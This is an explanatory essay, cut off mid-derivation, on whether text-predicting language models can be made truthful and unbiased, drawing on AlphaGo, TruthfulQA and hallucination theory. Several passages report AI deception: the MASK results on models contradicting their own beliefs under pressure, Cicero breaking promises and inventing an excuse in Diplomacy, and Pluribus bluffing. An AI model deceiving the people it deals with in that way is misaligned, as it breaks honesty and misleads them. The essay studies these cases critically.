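# Whether language models trained to produce plausible text can be made truthful and unbiased

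## What the question asks

Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text one small piece at a time. They learn to do this mainly from text that people wrote, such as web pages, books, forum posts and encyclopedia articles. Many people now use them to look up facts and to help with decisions about other people, so it matters whether their output is true and whether it treats people evenly. Both are in doubt because human writing contains many mistakes and prejudices, and the first stage of training rewards a model for continuing that writing well, without checking whether the text is true.

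### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the result. This process is the same whether the model is writing a sonnet or stating a drug dose. The higher a setting called temperature, the more often the software picks less probable tokens; at low temperature, it nearly always picks the most probable one.

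The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside its network. Pretraining, the first training stage, sets these weights. At each point in a very large body of text, the model gives a probability for the next token, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, this takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting model, before any further training, is called a base model.

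*What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on later training, states that "A base model does not answer you." The model instead continues the text it is given. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base received the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and the weekday on which 2009 began. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through further training, treated the same words as a question and replied in two sentences, naming Bush and giving the dates of his two terms.

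Post-training is everything that happens to a model after pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model instructions paired with good responses, and it keeps learning to predict the next token, but on this much narrower material. In reinforcement learning, the model produces whole responses, each response is scored, and training makes higher-scoring outputs more likely. How truthful the model becomes depends a great deal on where the score comes from. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare responses, and developers train a second model to predict those preferences and provide the score. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the score comes from checking whether an output is correct with a program or reference answer, such as whether a sum matches or code passes its tests.

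Until recently, post-training used little computing compared with pretraining. Lambert puts the reinforcement learning behind DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, at 147,000 chip-hours, against 2.8 million for pretraining the model underneath, though he adds that the scale of post-training has since grown dramatically. He thinks the popular view that post-training only draws out what the base model already holds fits light post-training but not the most heavily trained models. He also cites OLMoE, a small model whose average score on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48 after its developers revised the post-training and left most of the pretraining alone. This is evidence against the idea that pretraining settles how a model will behave, but the average measures general ability, so it is not direct evidence about falsehood.

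### Truthful, honest, accurate, calibrated

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to respond only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because his birthday is in autumn. Researchers call such outputs hallucinations, meaning plausible falsehoods stated as fact.

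A model asked a question like this can guess, as DeepSeek-V3 seems to have done. It can abstain, by saying "I don't know" or otherwise declining to answer. Or it can repeat an error it has learned, perhaps from a web page in its training text that gave the wrong date. Guessing and repeating a learned error are different failures, though people tend to call both "making things up".

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, separated two properties that everyday speech runs together. A system is truthful if, whenever it states something, that thing is true. It is honest if, whenever it states something, it believes that thing. To test the first you look at the world; to test the second you have to find out what the system believes. "Belief" need not imply an inner life here. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, take a model's belief to be the answer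 it gives consistently when nobody is pressing it to say anything in particular. They call a model accurate when that belief matches the facts. (Benchmarks often use "accuracy" more crudely, for the share of all questions a model gets right, so that an abstention counts the same as a wrong answer.)

In the birthday example, the model that abstains is truthful and honest but unhelpful. The model with the learned error is honest but untruthful, because it states exactly what it represents as true and the date is wrong. This failure is also hard to catch. Several detection methods repeat a question and look for disagreement among the answers, and *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that these methods can miss consistent errors.

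A model that guesses a date is untruthful unless the guess happens to be right. Whether it is also dishonest depends on the definition. For Evans and colleagues, an honest system asserts only what it believes, so a bare guess is dishonest. Ren and colleagues count a statement as a lie only if it contradicts a consistent belief. A model whose answers vary from July to June to January has no such belief, so its guess is not a lie. The stricter definition, from Evans and colleagues, seems better here because the model does not represent the guessed date as true.

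Calibration is a property of many answers taken together. When a calibrated model gives each of many answers a probability of 70%, about 70% of them are right, and the same holds at other levels. Similarly, it should rain on about 70% of the days for which a good forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain. Calibration does not by itself prevent falsehood. A model that has no information about a birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates is perfectly calibrated, but if it has to name a date, it will be wrong 364 times in 365. Calibration is useful because low probabilities indicate when the model should abstain.

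A model can also get the birthday wrong by representing the right date but stating another because the situation favours it. Ren and colleagues tested this with about 1,500 cases, each pairing neutral questions about a fact with a prompt that gives the model a reason to misstate it. Among ten prominent models, the share of cases in which a model contradicted its own belief ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, more training compute went with higher accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.87) and lower honesty (−0.60). These results are decent evidence that a model can know more without lying less. They are poor estimates of how often a current assistant lies in ordinary use, because the prompts were designed to provoke lies, the automated grading agreed with human labels 86% of the time, and the models date from early 2025 or before.

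Evans and colleagues preferred truthfulness as the standard for AI systems for two reasons. First, nobody has a dependable way to read the beliefs of an arbitrary system. Second, if training rewards honesty and also some convenient falsehood, a system can satisfy both by coming to believe the falsehood. Since no system can know everything, they proposed requiring systems only to avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that AI at the time could feasibly have recognised as such.

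As a working definition, bias is a systematic tilt, judged against a stated standard. If a model gets birthdays wrong but its errors are scattered over the calendar, they show no tilt. *Truth Machines* (Munn, Magee and Arora, 2023) describes a model whose errors did tilt one way: it often answered "America" where the right answer was Namibia, a much rarer word in its training text. The standard in that case is the correct answer, but for questions about groups of people, people often disagree about which standard to use.

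### The pessimistic argument

The case against truthful and unbiased language models usually starts from a comparison with programs that play games such as Go. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. Developers train a game program on an outcome that the rules of the game decide.
2. Developers first train a language model to match human text.
3. Human text contains falsehood and prejudice, and a model that matches it reproduces them.
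4. Later training removes them only in part.

Therefore nobody can make such a model fully truthful and unbiased.

The premise about games is there for contrast. Evans and colleagues note that agents which learned by playing against copies of themselves were rewarded directly for winning, and human mistakes about strategy don't change who wins. The conclusion does not strictly need this premise, because it would follow from the other three if they held in a strong enough form. But the comparison shows what pretraining lacks, and so suggests where to look for a remedy.

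Nobody disputes that developers begin by training on human text, and good examples support the claim that matching the text reproduces its faults. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, answered questions by stating that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck and that humans use 10% of their brains. Evans and colleagues offered the argument, which they called speculative, that this happened because GPT-3 was good at its training objective, so a larger model trained the same way would have the same problem. Munn and colleagues went further, arguing that a model of this kind "has no procedure for verification" and that one trained only on European texts from before 1500 would always describe the sun as going round the earth. They also cited a finding that the largest models were generally the least truthful, but Ren and colleagues report that even larger models reversed this trend on the same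 test, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

The premise also leaves out a source of error. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, showed that a calibrated base model must state falsehoods at some rate about arbitrary facts, such as a birthday, that its training data does not determine, even if that data contains no errors. So correcting only the bad text would not prevent all of a base model's falsehoods.

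The argument depends mostly on premise 4, where "only in part" has two possible meanings. It can describe the techniques people have tried. The *International AI Safety Report*, which covers evidence up to December 2025, supports the premise in this sense, finding that current techniques reduce failure rates, though not to the level that many high-stakes settings require. "Only in part" can also be a claim about every possible technique. The conclusion says "nobody", so it depends on this second claim, which a record of partial success does not establish.

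The best argument for the stronger claim is that post-training also relies on people. Munn and colleagues observe that 40 English-speaking workers rated the outputs of InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, that these workers disagreed with one another significantly, and that such workers bring their own ideas of what is true. Evans and colleagues similarly note that imitation and human feedback both treat humans as the source of ground truth. If the raters share a misconception, their ratings will not remove it. This limits training by human approval, but the argument is much weaker where a checker can determine whether an answer is correct. How much of what people ask can be checked this way is a separate empirical question. Kalai and colleagues deny that hallucination is inevitable in anything except a base model.

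Finally, the conclusion covers both truthfulness and bias, and it may hold for one but not the other. Somebody can look up the right answer to a question about a birthday, but there may be no such answer for how to describe a religious minority fairly. Success in reducing falsehood would therefore not show that the same methods reduce prejudice.

### Three readings of "can be made"

Making a model truthful and unbiased could mean eliminating all falsehood and bias, reducing them below the level in the text it learned from, or reducing them enough for a particular use. The evidence may well show that one of these is possible and another is not.

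Evans and colleagues say that perfect truthfulness is impossible in practice, as it is for encyclopedias and professors. Yet a system can avoid every falsehood by stating nothing. Kalai and colleagues describe a slightly more useful system, which answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does calculations, and says "I don't know" to everything else. So a claim about perfect truthfulness means little unless we know which questions the model has to answer.

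A model trained to imitate can sometimes do better than the sources it imitates. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes small language models trained to predict the next character in records of online chess games, using only games by players below a rating ceiling. The models received no ratings and no reward for winning. In the paper's idealised setting, a model that perfectly reproduces the mixture of its sources cannot beat the best of them, because its expected score is the average of theirs. Sampling at low temperature changes this by favouring the most probable moves. Always taking the most probable move amounts to a majority vote among the players, which filters out blunders that differ from player to player. With ceilings of 1000 and 1300, the models reached ratings of around 1500. The model with a ceiling of 1500 did not surpass it, which the paper attributes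 to a lack of diversity in its data.

So a model trained by imitation can outperform its best source. But a vote removes only the errors that people make separately. If most of the text on a subject repeats the same myth or slur, taking the most probable continuation will make the model repeat it more often. The experiment was also possible only because chess has a settled measure of skill.

What counts as "well enough" depends on what the model is used for. Evans and colleagues expected standards to differ by domain, for example between legal information and television recommendations, and expected the minimum standard to rise as systems improve. An error rate that would go unnoticed in one setting can rule a model out in another.

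The word "fully" makes the pessimistic conclusion a claim about perfection. Someone who cites that conclusion as a reason to keep a model out of a clinic or a hiring office is claiming that the model is unfit for that use, and supporting that claim requires the model's error rates on the questions it would be asked there.

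## Winning a game and continuing a text

The pessimistic argument starts from the claim that developers train a game program on an outcome that the rules decide, but first train a language model to match human text. Go is a good test of this contrast because researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained Go networks both ways and compared them.

### From human games to rules alone

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A player has about 250 legal moves at each turn and a game lasts about 150 turns, so no computer can examine every continuation. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) described AlphaGo, the first program to beat a professional player at the full-sized game.

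AlphaGo's developers first trained a neural network to imitate human players. They used 30 million positions from games on an online Go server, and trained the network to make the human player's move in each position more probable. On positions not used in training, it predicted the human move 57.0% of the time, against 44.4% for the best earlier system. Pretraining a language model works the same way, with text in place of board positions and tokens in place of moves.

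They then made a copy of this network and had it play against earlier versions of itself. Each game gave a result $z$, which was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The rules for changing the weights in imitation and in self-play are almost the same:

$$\text{imitation:}\quad \Delta\sigma \propto \frac{\partial \log p_\sigma(a \mid s)}{\partial \sigma} \qquad\qquad \text{self-play:}\quad \Delta\rho \propto \frac{\partial \log p_\rho(a \mid s)}{\partial \rho}\, z$$

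Here $s$ is a board position, $a$ is a move, $p$ is the probability the network gives that move, and $\sigma$ and $\rho$ are the weights of the two networks. The fraction is the direction in which to change the weights to make move $a$ more probable. In imitation, $a$ is the human's move, and the change always makes it more probable. In self-play, $a$ is the network's own move, and multiplying by $z$ makes it more probable after a win and less probable after a loss. The network trained on results beat the imitating network in more than 80% of their games.

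AlphaGo still benefited from human data. When it searched ahead, the network that imitated people was better at suggesting moves to consider than the network trained on results, although it was the weaker player on its own. Silver and colleagues guessed that this was because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while training on results concentrates on the single best one. The version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 and the similar one that beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016 both relied heavily on human games, so Premise 1 is only partly true of them.

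Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero from random weights, using no human games (*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*). The program played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days. After 36 hours it was stronger than the earlier version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0.

In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) extended the method to chess and to shogi, or Japanese chess, under the name AlphaZero. They published the final match results a year later in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. In 1,000 chess games against Stockfish, a champion chess program, AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6. It won 91.2% of its shogi games against the champion program Elmo. The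 method carries over from game to game, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each one. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

### Where the result enters

A loss is a formula that gives a penalty, and training changes the weights to make the penalty smaller. For each board position, AlphaGo Zero's network outputs a list $\mathbf{p}$ of probabilities for the possible moves and a single number $v$, between −1 and +1, which predicts the result of the game. Silver and colleagues trained it on this loss:

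$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The value term, $(z - v)^2$, compares the predicted result, $v$, with the real one, $z$. If the network predicts $v = 0.6$ and the player to move loses, the penalty is $(-1 - 0.6)^2 = 2.56$. For the same loss, a prediction of $v = -0.6$ gives a penalty of 0.16.

The policy term, $-\boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p}$, compares the network's move probabilities, $\mathbf{p}$, with another list, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, produced by a search. Before each move, the program simulated 1,600 continuations, using the current network to decide which moves to explore, and $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ reflects how often the simulations tried each move. The term equals $-\sum_a \pi_a \log p_a$, where the sum is over all moves $a$, and for a given $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ it is smallest when $\mathbf{p}$ equals $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. The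 search usually finds better moves than the network does alone, so the policy term trains the network to favor those moves without searching, and the next round of searches uses the improved network.

The last term, $c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$, penalises large weights, where $\theta$ stands for all the weights and $c$ is 0.0001. It helps keep the network from fitting chance features of particular games, and it does not depend on who won.

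So the result $z$ appears only in the value term and affects the moves indirectly. The program trains $v$ on the results, the search runs more simulations of moves that lead to positions with a high $v$, and the policy term then raises the probability of those moves. When a simulation reaches the end of a game, the program scores it by the rules.

### The text predictor's loss

The cross-entropy loss of pretraining, for a text of $T$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, is

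$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

This loss is the average negative log of the probability the model gave to each actual next token. It has the same form as AlphaGo Zero's policy term, which is also a cross-entropy, but its target is the token a human writer put down rather than the outcome of a search. The language model's loss also has no term corresponding to $z$, the result of the game.

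Suppose that in the training text the words "From the Moon, the Great Wall of China is" continue with "visible" 70% of the time and "invisible" 30% of the time. (The wall is not visible from the Moon; the percentages are invented.) Compare a model that matches these shares with one that gives the true word a probability of 0.99:

$$-(0.7 \ln 0.7 + 0.3 \ln 0.3) \approx 0.61$$

$$-(0.7 \ln 0.01 + 0.3 \ln 0.99) \approx 3.23$$

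The loss is measured in nats because it uses natural logarithms. The model that gives the true word a probability near 1 has more than five times the loss of the model that matches the text. Its loss is also much higher than the 0.69 of an uninformed model that gives each word a probability of 0.5. If $q$ is the probability given to the true word, the loss is $-0.3 \ln q - 0.7 \ln(1 - q)$, which is lowest at exactly $q = 0.3$. If someone corrected the model by hand and then resumed pretraining on the same text, training would move it back towards the myth.

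The example treats all the texts as indistinguishable, but real texts usually aren't. An astronomy textbook and a page of pub-quiz trivia read differently well before either mentions the Great Wall. A model can lower its loss by giving "invisible" a high probability after the textbook's style and a low one after the trivia page's. Pretraining therefore rewards a model for learning which writers get a fact right, but not for stating that fact when the surrounding text resembles the writers who get it wrong. Later training might be able to use information that the base model has but doesn't reliably express.

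Suppose that in some Go position 70% of experts play move A and 30% play move B, but A wins 48% of the games that follow and B wins 55%. A network trained to predict expert moves is, like the text predictor, rewarded for matching the experts' frequencies, so it should give A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.3. But if a win scores +1 and a loss −1, A is worth $0.48 - 0.52 = -0.04$ on average and B is worth $0.55 - 0.45 = +0.10$. Self-play training uses the results of games and not the experts' preference for A, so as it continues, the search should run more of its simulations on B, and the policy term should shift the network toward B too.

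### The same loss with human moves as the target

Silver and colleagues tested a version of this contrast. They trained a second network, with the same architecture as AlphaGo Zero, on human games from the online server. They kept the same loss but replaced the search probabilities $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ with the human's move, given probability 1, and greatly reduced the weight of the value term.

They then tested both networks on professional games. The network trained on human moves predicted 54.3% of the professionals' moves, and the self-play network predicted 49.0%. Although the self-play network was worse at predicting experts' moves, it was better at playing. It started out weaker, overtook the human-trained player within the first 24 hours of training, and ended up much stronger.

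The human games used for training were amateur games, so a network trained only on professional games might have played better. Only the self-play network learned from the output of a search, so the experiment doesn't show how much of its advantage came from learning from results and how much came from learning from lookahead. The size of the gap is therefore specific to this setup, but I don't think either point makes imitation a route to the strongest play.

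The self-play network also did better at predicting who would win professional games, which looks like a test of knowledge about human games. Silver and colleagues' table of results gives a mean squared error of 0.177 for the self-play network and 0.207 for the human-trained one, though the paper's running text reverses the two figures. The reduced value term may explain part of the difference.

AlphaGo Zero had never seen a human game, yet it chose the professional's move about half the time, presumably because many professional moves are good. It also rediscovered several of the standard corner sequences that professionals play. At 47 hours of training, the sequence it played most often was one common in professional play, but it later switched to a previously unknown variation. Because it was trained on the results of games, it kept the human habits that won and dropped others.

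AlphaGo Master, a program from early 2017, is a closer parallel to a language model because its training began with imitation of human games. It used the same learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but kept some handcrafted inputs. It beat top professionals 60–0 in online games, so starting from human data did not limit it to human-level play once it was learning from results. AlphaGo Zero later beat it by 89 games to 11, but the programs differed in too many ways to attribute that margin to habits learned from human games.

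### What Go supplied

AlphaGo Zero lost the habits of human players because its developers could do without human data. Three features of Go allowed this.

- **Exact rules.** The program had the full list of legal moves in every position and could compute precisely what each move would lead to.
- **A simulator that needs no people.** A longer training run produced 29 million games in about 40 days without human involvement. The computing was not free: AlphaZero used 5,000 specialised chips just to generate its games.
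- **An undisputed result.** Even this took a decision. Human scoring conventions don't give a well-defined score if play stops before the players have settled their boundaries, so Silver and colleagues used a scoring rule that a computer can apply anyway.

Language offers no equivalent of the first two for most subjects. A model that had never seen human text could not answer in English. The rules of Go determine which positions win, so a program can discover new, correct information about Go by playing more games. A stranger's birthday can't be computed from the rules of English, so a model can only learn it if someone has recorded it. If developers removed human data to get rid of human error, they would remove most of the subject matter too.

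### When misleading people wins

The contrast between games and text can also make winning seem closer to truth than it is. Only one of AlphaGo Zero's outputs, its prediction $v$, resembles a statement, and the value term rewards its accuracy, while the moves are chosen only to win. In Go, accurate prediction and winning work well together because both players see the whole board. Silver and colleagues described their method as most directly applicable to games of this type, in which one player's gain is the other's loss and nothing is hidden.

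In poker, players hide their cards, but opponents soon learn to fold against someone who bets only with strong hands. In a simplified final round with 100 chips in the pot, one player holds either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one and can bet 100. The opponent must risk 100 to win 200, so calling breaks even when one bet in three is a bluff. If the first player bluffs less often, the opponent can fold every time and the strong hands earn nothing extra. The best strategy against a skilled opponent therefore includes misleading bets at a specific rate.

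Pluribus, which Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm presented in 2019, learned its basic strategy for six-player poker by playing against copies of itself, and went on to beat elite professionals. It had no human games to imitate, and learned to bluff because bluffing makes money. A bet isn't an assertion, so calling Pluribus dishonest wouldn't be quite accurate, but it is a clear example of an exact, rule-based reward favouring behaviour that creates false beliefs.

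In Diplomacy, seven players control the powers of early twentieth-century Europe. They negotiate in private and then submit their moves at the same time, and nothing obliges them to keep their agreements. In 2022 Meta presented Cicero, which combined a language model trained on messages from human games with a planning system that looked for strong moves. In an online league, Cicero placed in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. Meta described it as largely honest and helpful towards the players it spoke to. Cicero based its messages on the moves it was planning at the time, so in principle it could promise what it planned to do and break the promise only after the plan had changed.

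Peter Park and colleagues disputed this description in 2023, using transcripts of Cicero's games. In one, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move against England in the North Sea, then told England it would help defend the North Sea. Park and colleagues read this as deception planned in advance, which a later change of plan can't excuse. In another game, a technical fault took Cicero offline for ten minutes. When a player asked where it had been, it said it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

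These falsehoods probably have different origins. The promise to England helped Cicero's position in the game. The claim about a girlfriend had no obvious benefit and is the sort of excuse a human player might type, so it seems more likely to have come from imitation. Cicero learned from game scores and human text, and neither gave it an incentive to tell the truth. Meta had to try to design honesty in, and according to Park and colleagues, the design did not always prevent falsehoods.

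### Gaps in a win signal

Training on results has a weakness even where truth and winning coincide. KataGo is a strong open-source Go program that learned mainly through self-play, as AlphaZero did. In 2022 a team including Tony Wang and Adam Gleave trained an opposing program to find positions that KataGo handled badly. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at settings that the team judged superhuman. The program was not good at Go in general, and amateurs could beat it.

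The most effective attack led KataGo to form a ring of connected stones and then slowly surrounded it. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late to save the stones. People could learn the attack, and one strong amateur used it to beat top Go programs without a computer's help during play. A plausible explanation is that such rings seldom came up when KataGo played itself, so it rarely lost a game by misjudging them. Work published in 2024 found that defences stopped the known attacks but not newly trained ones.

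Under the rules of Go, every one of those misjudgements would have counted as a loss, but only if the position had come up in training. Even an exact checker can correct only the errors that occur in training. A language model that learns from checked answers has the same limit, and it can be asked far more kinds of question than there are kinds of Go position that matter.

### Learning from consequences

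David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, think AI should return to this way of learning. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that imitating people can reproduce many human abilities but is unlikely to go beyond them on many important subjects. They also object to relying on human ratings, because when an expert judges an answer before anyone has acted on it, the system can't discover a better answer that the expert fails to appreciate.

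They propose "grounded rewards", signals that come from the consequences of a system's actions. In one of their examples, an expert could judge a cake recipe by reading it, but a grounded reward would come from someone who ate the cake and reported whether it tasted good. Similarly, a tutoring system could learn from exam results, and a health assistant from a user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity. The user would set a broad goal, and another network would choose and combine such measurements into a reward. The user's feedback could then correct that reward.

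Silver and Sutton's argument applies to inherited error. They suggest that a system trained on the thinking of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem through spirits, and one trained 300 years ago through Newton's mechanics. People got past each of these by making predictions and running experiments. Silver and Sutton expect a system without a similar check to become an "echo chamber of existing human knowledge". Munn and colleagues make a similar point about a model trained on medieval texts. Silver and Sutton's claim is a little too strong for a model trained today, because today's text includes the results of a great many experiments, and a model that imitates it inherits some of the corrections along with the errors.

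The best evidence for their proposal comes from mathematics. AlphaProof, a DeepMind system, started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated around 100 million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs. It reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Much like AlphaGo Master, it learned first from human data and then from corrections, which in its case came from the proof checker.

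Silver has since argued for going further. According to Physics World, he told an audience in Heidelberg that giving AI existing human knowledge doesn't answer the field's deepest question, which is how AI can learn for itself. His company, Ineffable Intelligence, aims to use no pretraining and no human data, according to *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* by Sequoia Capital, an investor in the company. That stated aim isn't evidence that the approach can produce a system that answers questions about the world.

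The obvious objection is that most questions, unlike games, have no score. Silver and Sutton concede that earlier game-playing systems never moved from closed problems with precisely defined rewards to open-ended real-world problems. They answer that the world has many measurable signals, and they list dozens, including cost, exam results, crop yields, profit, sales and likes.

The signals on that list are of limited help for truthfulness, because most of them measure whether an answer had a good effect, not whether it was true. An assistant rewarded for a user's activity levels could score well by exaggerating the dangers of sitting down, and one rewarded with likes could do so by repeating the myth about the Great Wall, if readers enjoy it. This is the poker problem again, but here people take the output as information. And a wrong date for a medieval battle may have no measurable consequences,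 even though a historian could show that it was wrong.

Some questions have results that track truth closely. A weather forecast can be compared with the weather, and a program either passes its tests or fails them. Other results arrive late; Silver and Sutton note that a new drug needs trials that nobody can complete overnight. With prejudice, the difficulty is that the measurement itself may depend on people's judgments. An employer could give a hiring model a seemingly grounded reward based on how well the people it recommends later perform. But the employer never observes how the rejected applicants would have performed, and if managers' ratings define good performance, any prejudice in those ratings becomes part of the score.

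## Why a good predictor of text states falsehoods

The third premise of the pessimistic argument is that human text contains falsehood and prejudice, and that a model that matches the text reproduces them. The claim about falsehood is easier to test, because people can look up the answers to many questions. A base model sometimes states a falsehood because people wrote it often enough for the model to learn it. It also states falsehoods that nobody wrote, and would do so even if every sentence in its training data were true.

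### Errors that people wrote down

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) is the best-known test for copied error. It defines an "imitative falsehood" as a false answer that is a likely continuation given the model's training text. GPT-3 gave 14812 as the product of 1241 and 123, about a tenth of the correct answer, because it had not learned to multiply. Nothing on the web favours that number. But when it answered that coughing can help stop a heart attack, it was repeating a popular belief. A larger model fits its training text better, so it should make fewer arithmetic mistakes but repeat more of the popular beliefs in that text.

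Lin and colleagues wrote 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law, conspiracy theories and fiction, and aimed for questions that some people would answer falsely. They tested their first questions on the largest GPT-3, discarded those it consistently answered correctly, and kept 437. They used that experience to write 380 more without testing them. An answer counts as truthful unless it asserts something false, so "No comment" is truthful. The graders separately recorded whether each answer was informative.

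A human participant with internet access gave true answers 94% of the time. The best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, did so 58% of the time. Many of its true answers were uninformative, and only 21% of its answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the participant's. Larger models were less truthful. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size.

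Selecting questions because GPT-3 got them wrong lowers GPT-3's score, and the errors might come from odd phrasing rather than misconceptions. But Lin and colleagues found the same decline with size in the GPT-Neo/J models, which were not used to filter the questions. When they changed one to three words in a question to turn it into ordinary trivia of the same form, larger models did better than smaller ones. Paraphrasing the questions barely changed the scores. These results are good evidence that the models of 2021 were copying human misconceptions.

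The decline with size has not lasted. In January 2025, *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa*, by the benchmark's developers, reported that the most capable models now often scored highest and that even base models seemed to improve with size. The developers were unsure whether this held when models write their own answers instead of choosing from a list. At the same level of general ability, base models still scored well below post-trained models.

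Nobody has established why larger base models stopped getting worse. The Great Wall example suggests that a larger model may be better at recognising when a question is worded like those on pages that correct myths. Newer models may also have trained on the questions and their answers, which have been on the web since 2021.

Multiple-choice scores on this benchmark also need careful interpretation because the original answer options gave clues to the correct one. Alex Turner (TurnTrout, 2025) showed in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that a simple decision tree could in theory score 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. Several of the wrong options were often paraphrases of each other, so the odd one out was more likely to be correct. The developers responded with a version that offers one true and one false answer. Nearly all models scored higher on it than on the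 original, which suggests that they had not been relying on this trick.

The new version has a similar flaw. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, trained a classifier on six surface features of the answers, such as length, hedging words and number of negations. Without seeing the questions, it correctly labelled 68.9% of the answers as true or false, compared with 50% for guessing. Negation mattered most, which is unsurprising because the true answer to a question about a myth is often a denial. Removing the pairs in which these features most clearly revealed the true answer left 476 of the original 790, and the features were almost useless on those.

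The classifier's result means that a multiple-choice score partly measures something other than truthfulness. It does not show that any language model uses the same cues, because the classifier learned them from labelled TruthfulQA answers. This criticism does not apply to the main results of 2021, which came from answers that the models wrote and people graded.

### Errors from flawless text

A model can produce falsehoods even if every sentence in its training data is true. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a sentence reporting that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday at Salumeria. A phone keyboard trained on such sentences should suggest "sandwich" after "tuna", and the suggestion will often be right. But if the keyboard's model writes new sentences of this sort, almost all of them will be false, because most combinations of person, dish, place and day never happened.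 A good predictor has to give some probability to many things that somebody might have written, and most of those are untrue.

In 2025 Kalai and colleagues generalised the point by comparing two tasks, generating valid statements and recognising them. They divide the plausible strings a model might produce into a set $\mathcal{V}$ of valid strings and a set $\mathcal{E}$ of errors. "I don't know" belongs to $\mathcal{V}$. In their Is-It-Valid problem, a classifier must label each string it is given as valid or erroneous. Half the strings come from the same source as the training data, so they are valid. The other half are errors picked uniformly at random.

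Any language model can serve as this classifier. Label a string valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of possible errors, and label it an error otherwise. Let $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ be the share of strings that this rule mislabels, and let $\text{err}$ be the probability that the model produces an error when it generates text. Then

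$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} \;-\; \delta, \qquad \delta = |\hat{p}(A) - p(A)|$$

Here $A$ is the set of strings above the threshold, $\hat{p}(A)$ is the share of the model's output that falls in $A$, and $p(A)$ is the share of the training source that does. The correction $\delta$ therefore measures miscalibration at this one threshold. The ratio $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ is small when there are many more possible errors than valid answers.

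The rule mislabels an error when the model produces it with a probability above the threshold of $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, which is also the chance of picking that error at random from $\mathcal{E}$. The mislabeled errors therefore make up at least as large a share of the model's output as they do of the test's random half.

The rule can also mislabel a valid string by placing it below the threshold. If 30% of the training source lies below the threshold, then 30% of a calibrated model's output does too, to within $\delta$. Almost all of that output must be errors, because at most $|\mathcal{V}|$ valid strings lie below the threshold and each has a probability of at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. Adding the two contributions gives the bound, with a factor of 2 because each group makes up half of the test.

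Leaving aside "I don't know", a question about a person's birthday has one valid answer and 364 errors. If the training data contain no information about the birthday, the model assigns each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the rule labels every date an error. Its only mistake is the true date, which makes up half the test, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} = 1/2$. No date's probability is above the threshold, so $\delta = 0$. The bound therefore puts the model's error rate at no less than $1 - 1/364 \approx 0.9973$, and the actual rate, 364/365, is 0.9973 to the same precision.

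The bound implies that a model makes errors only when $\delta$ is small. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors. The bound allows this because the model puts all its probability on a string that people seldom write, which makes its $\delta$ large.

Cross-entropy training works against that escape. Multiply the model's probability for every string in $A$ by a factor $s$, then rescale all the probabilities so that they again add up to 1. At $s = 1$, the loss $L$ changes with $s$ at the rate

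$$\frac{dL}{ds} = \hat{p}(A) - p(A)$$
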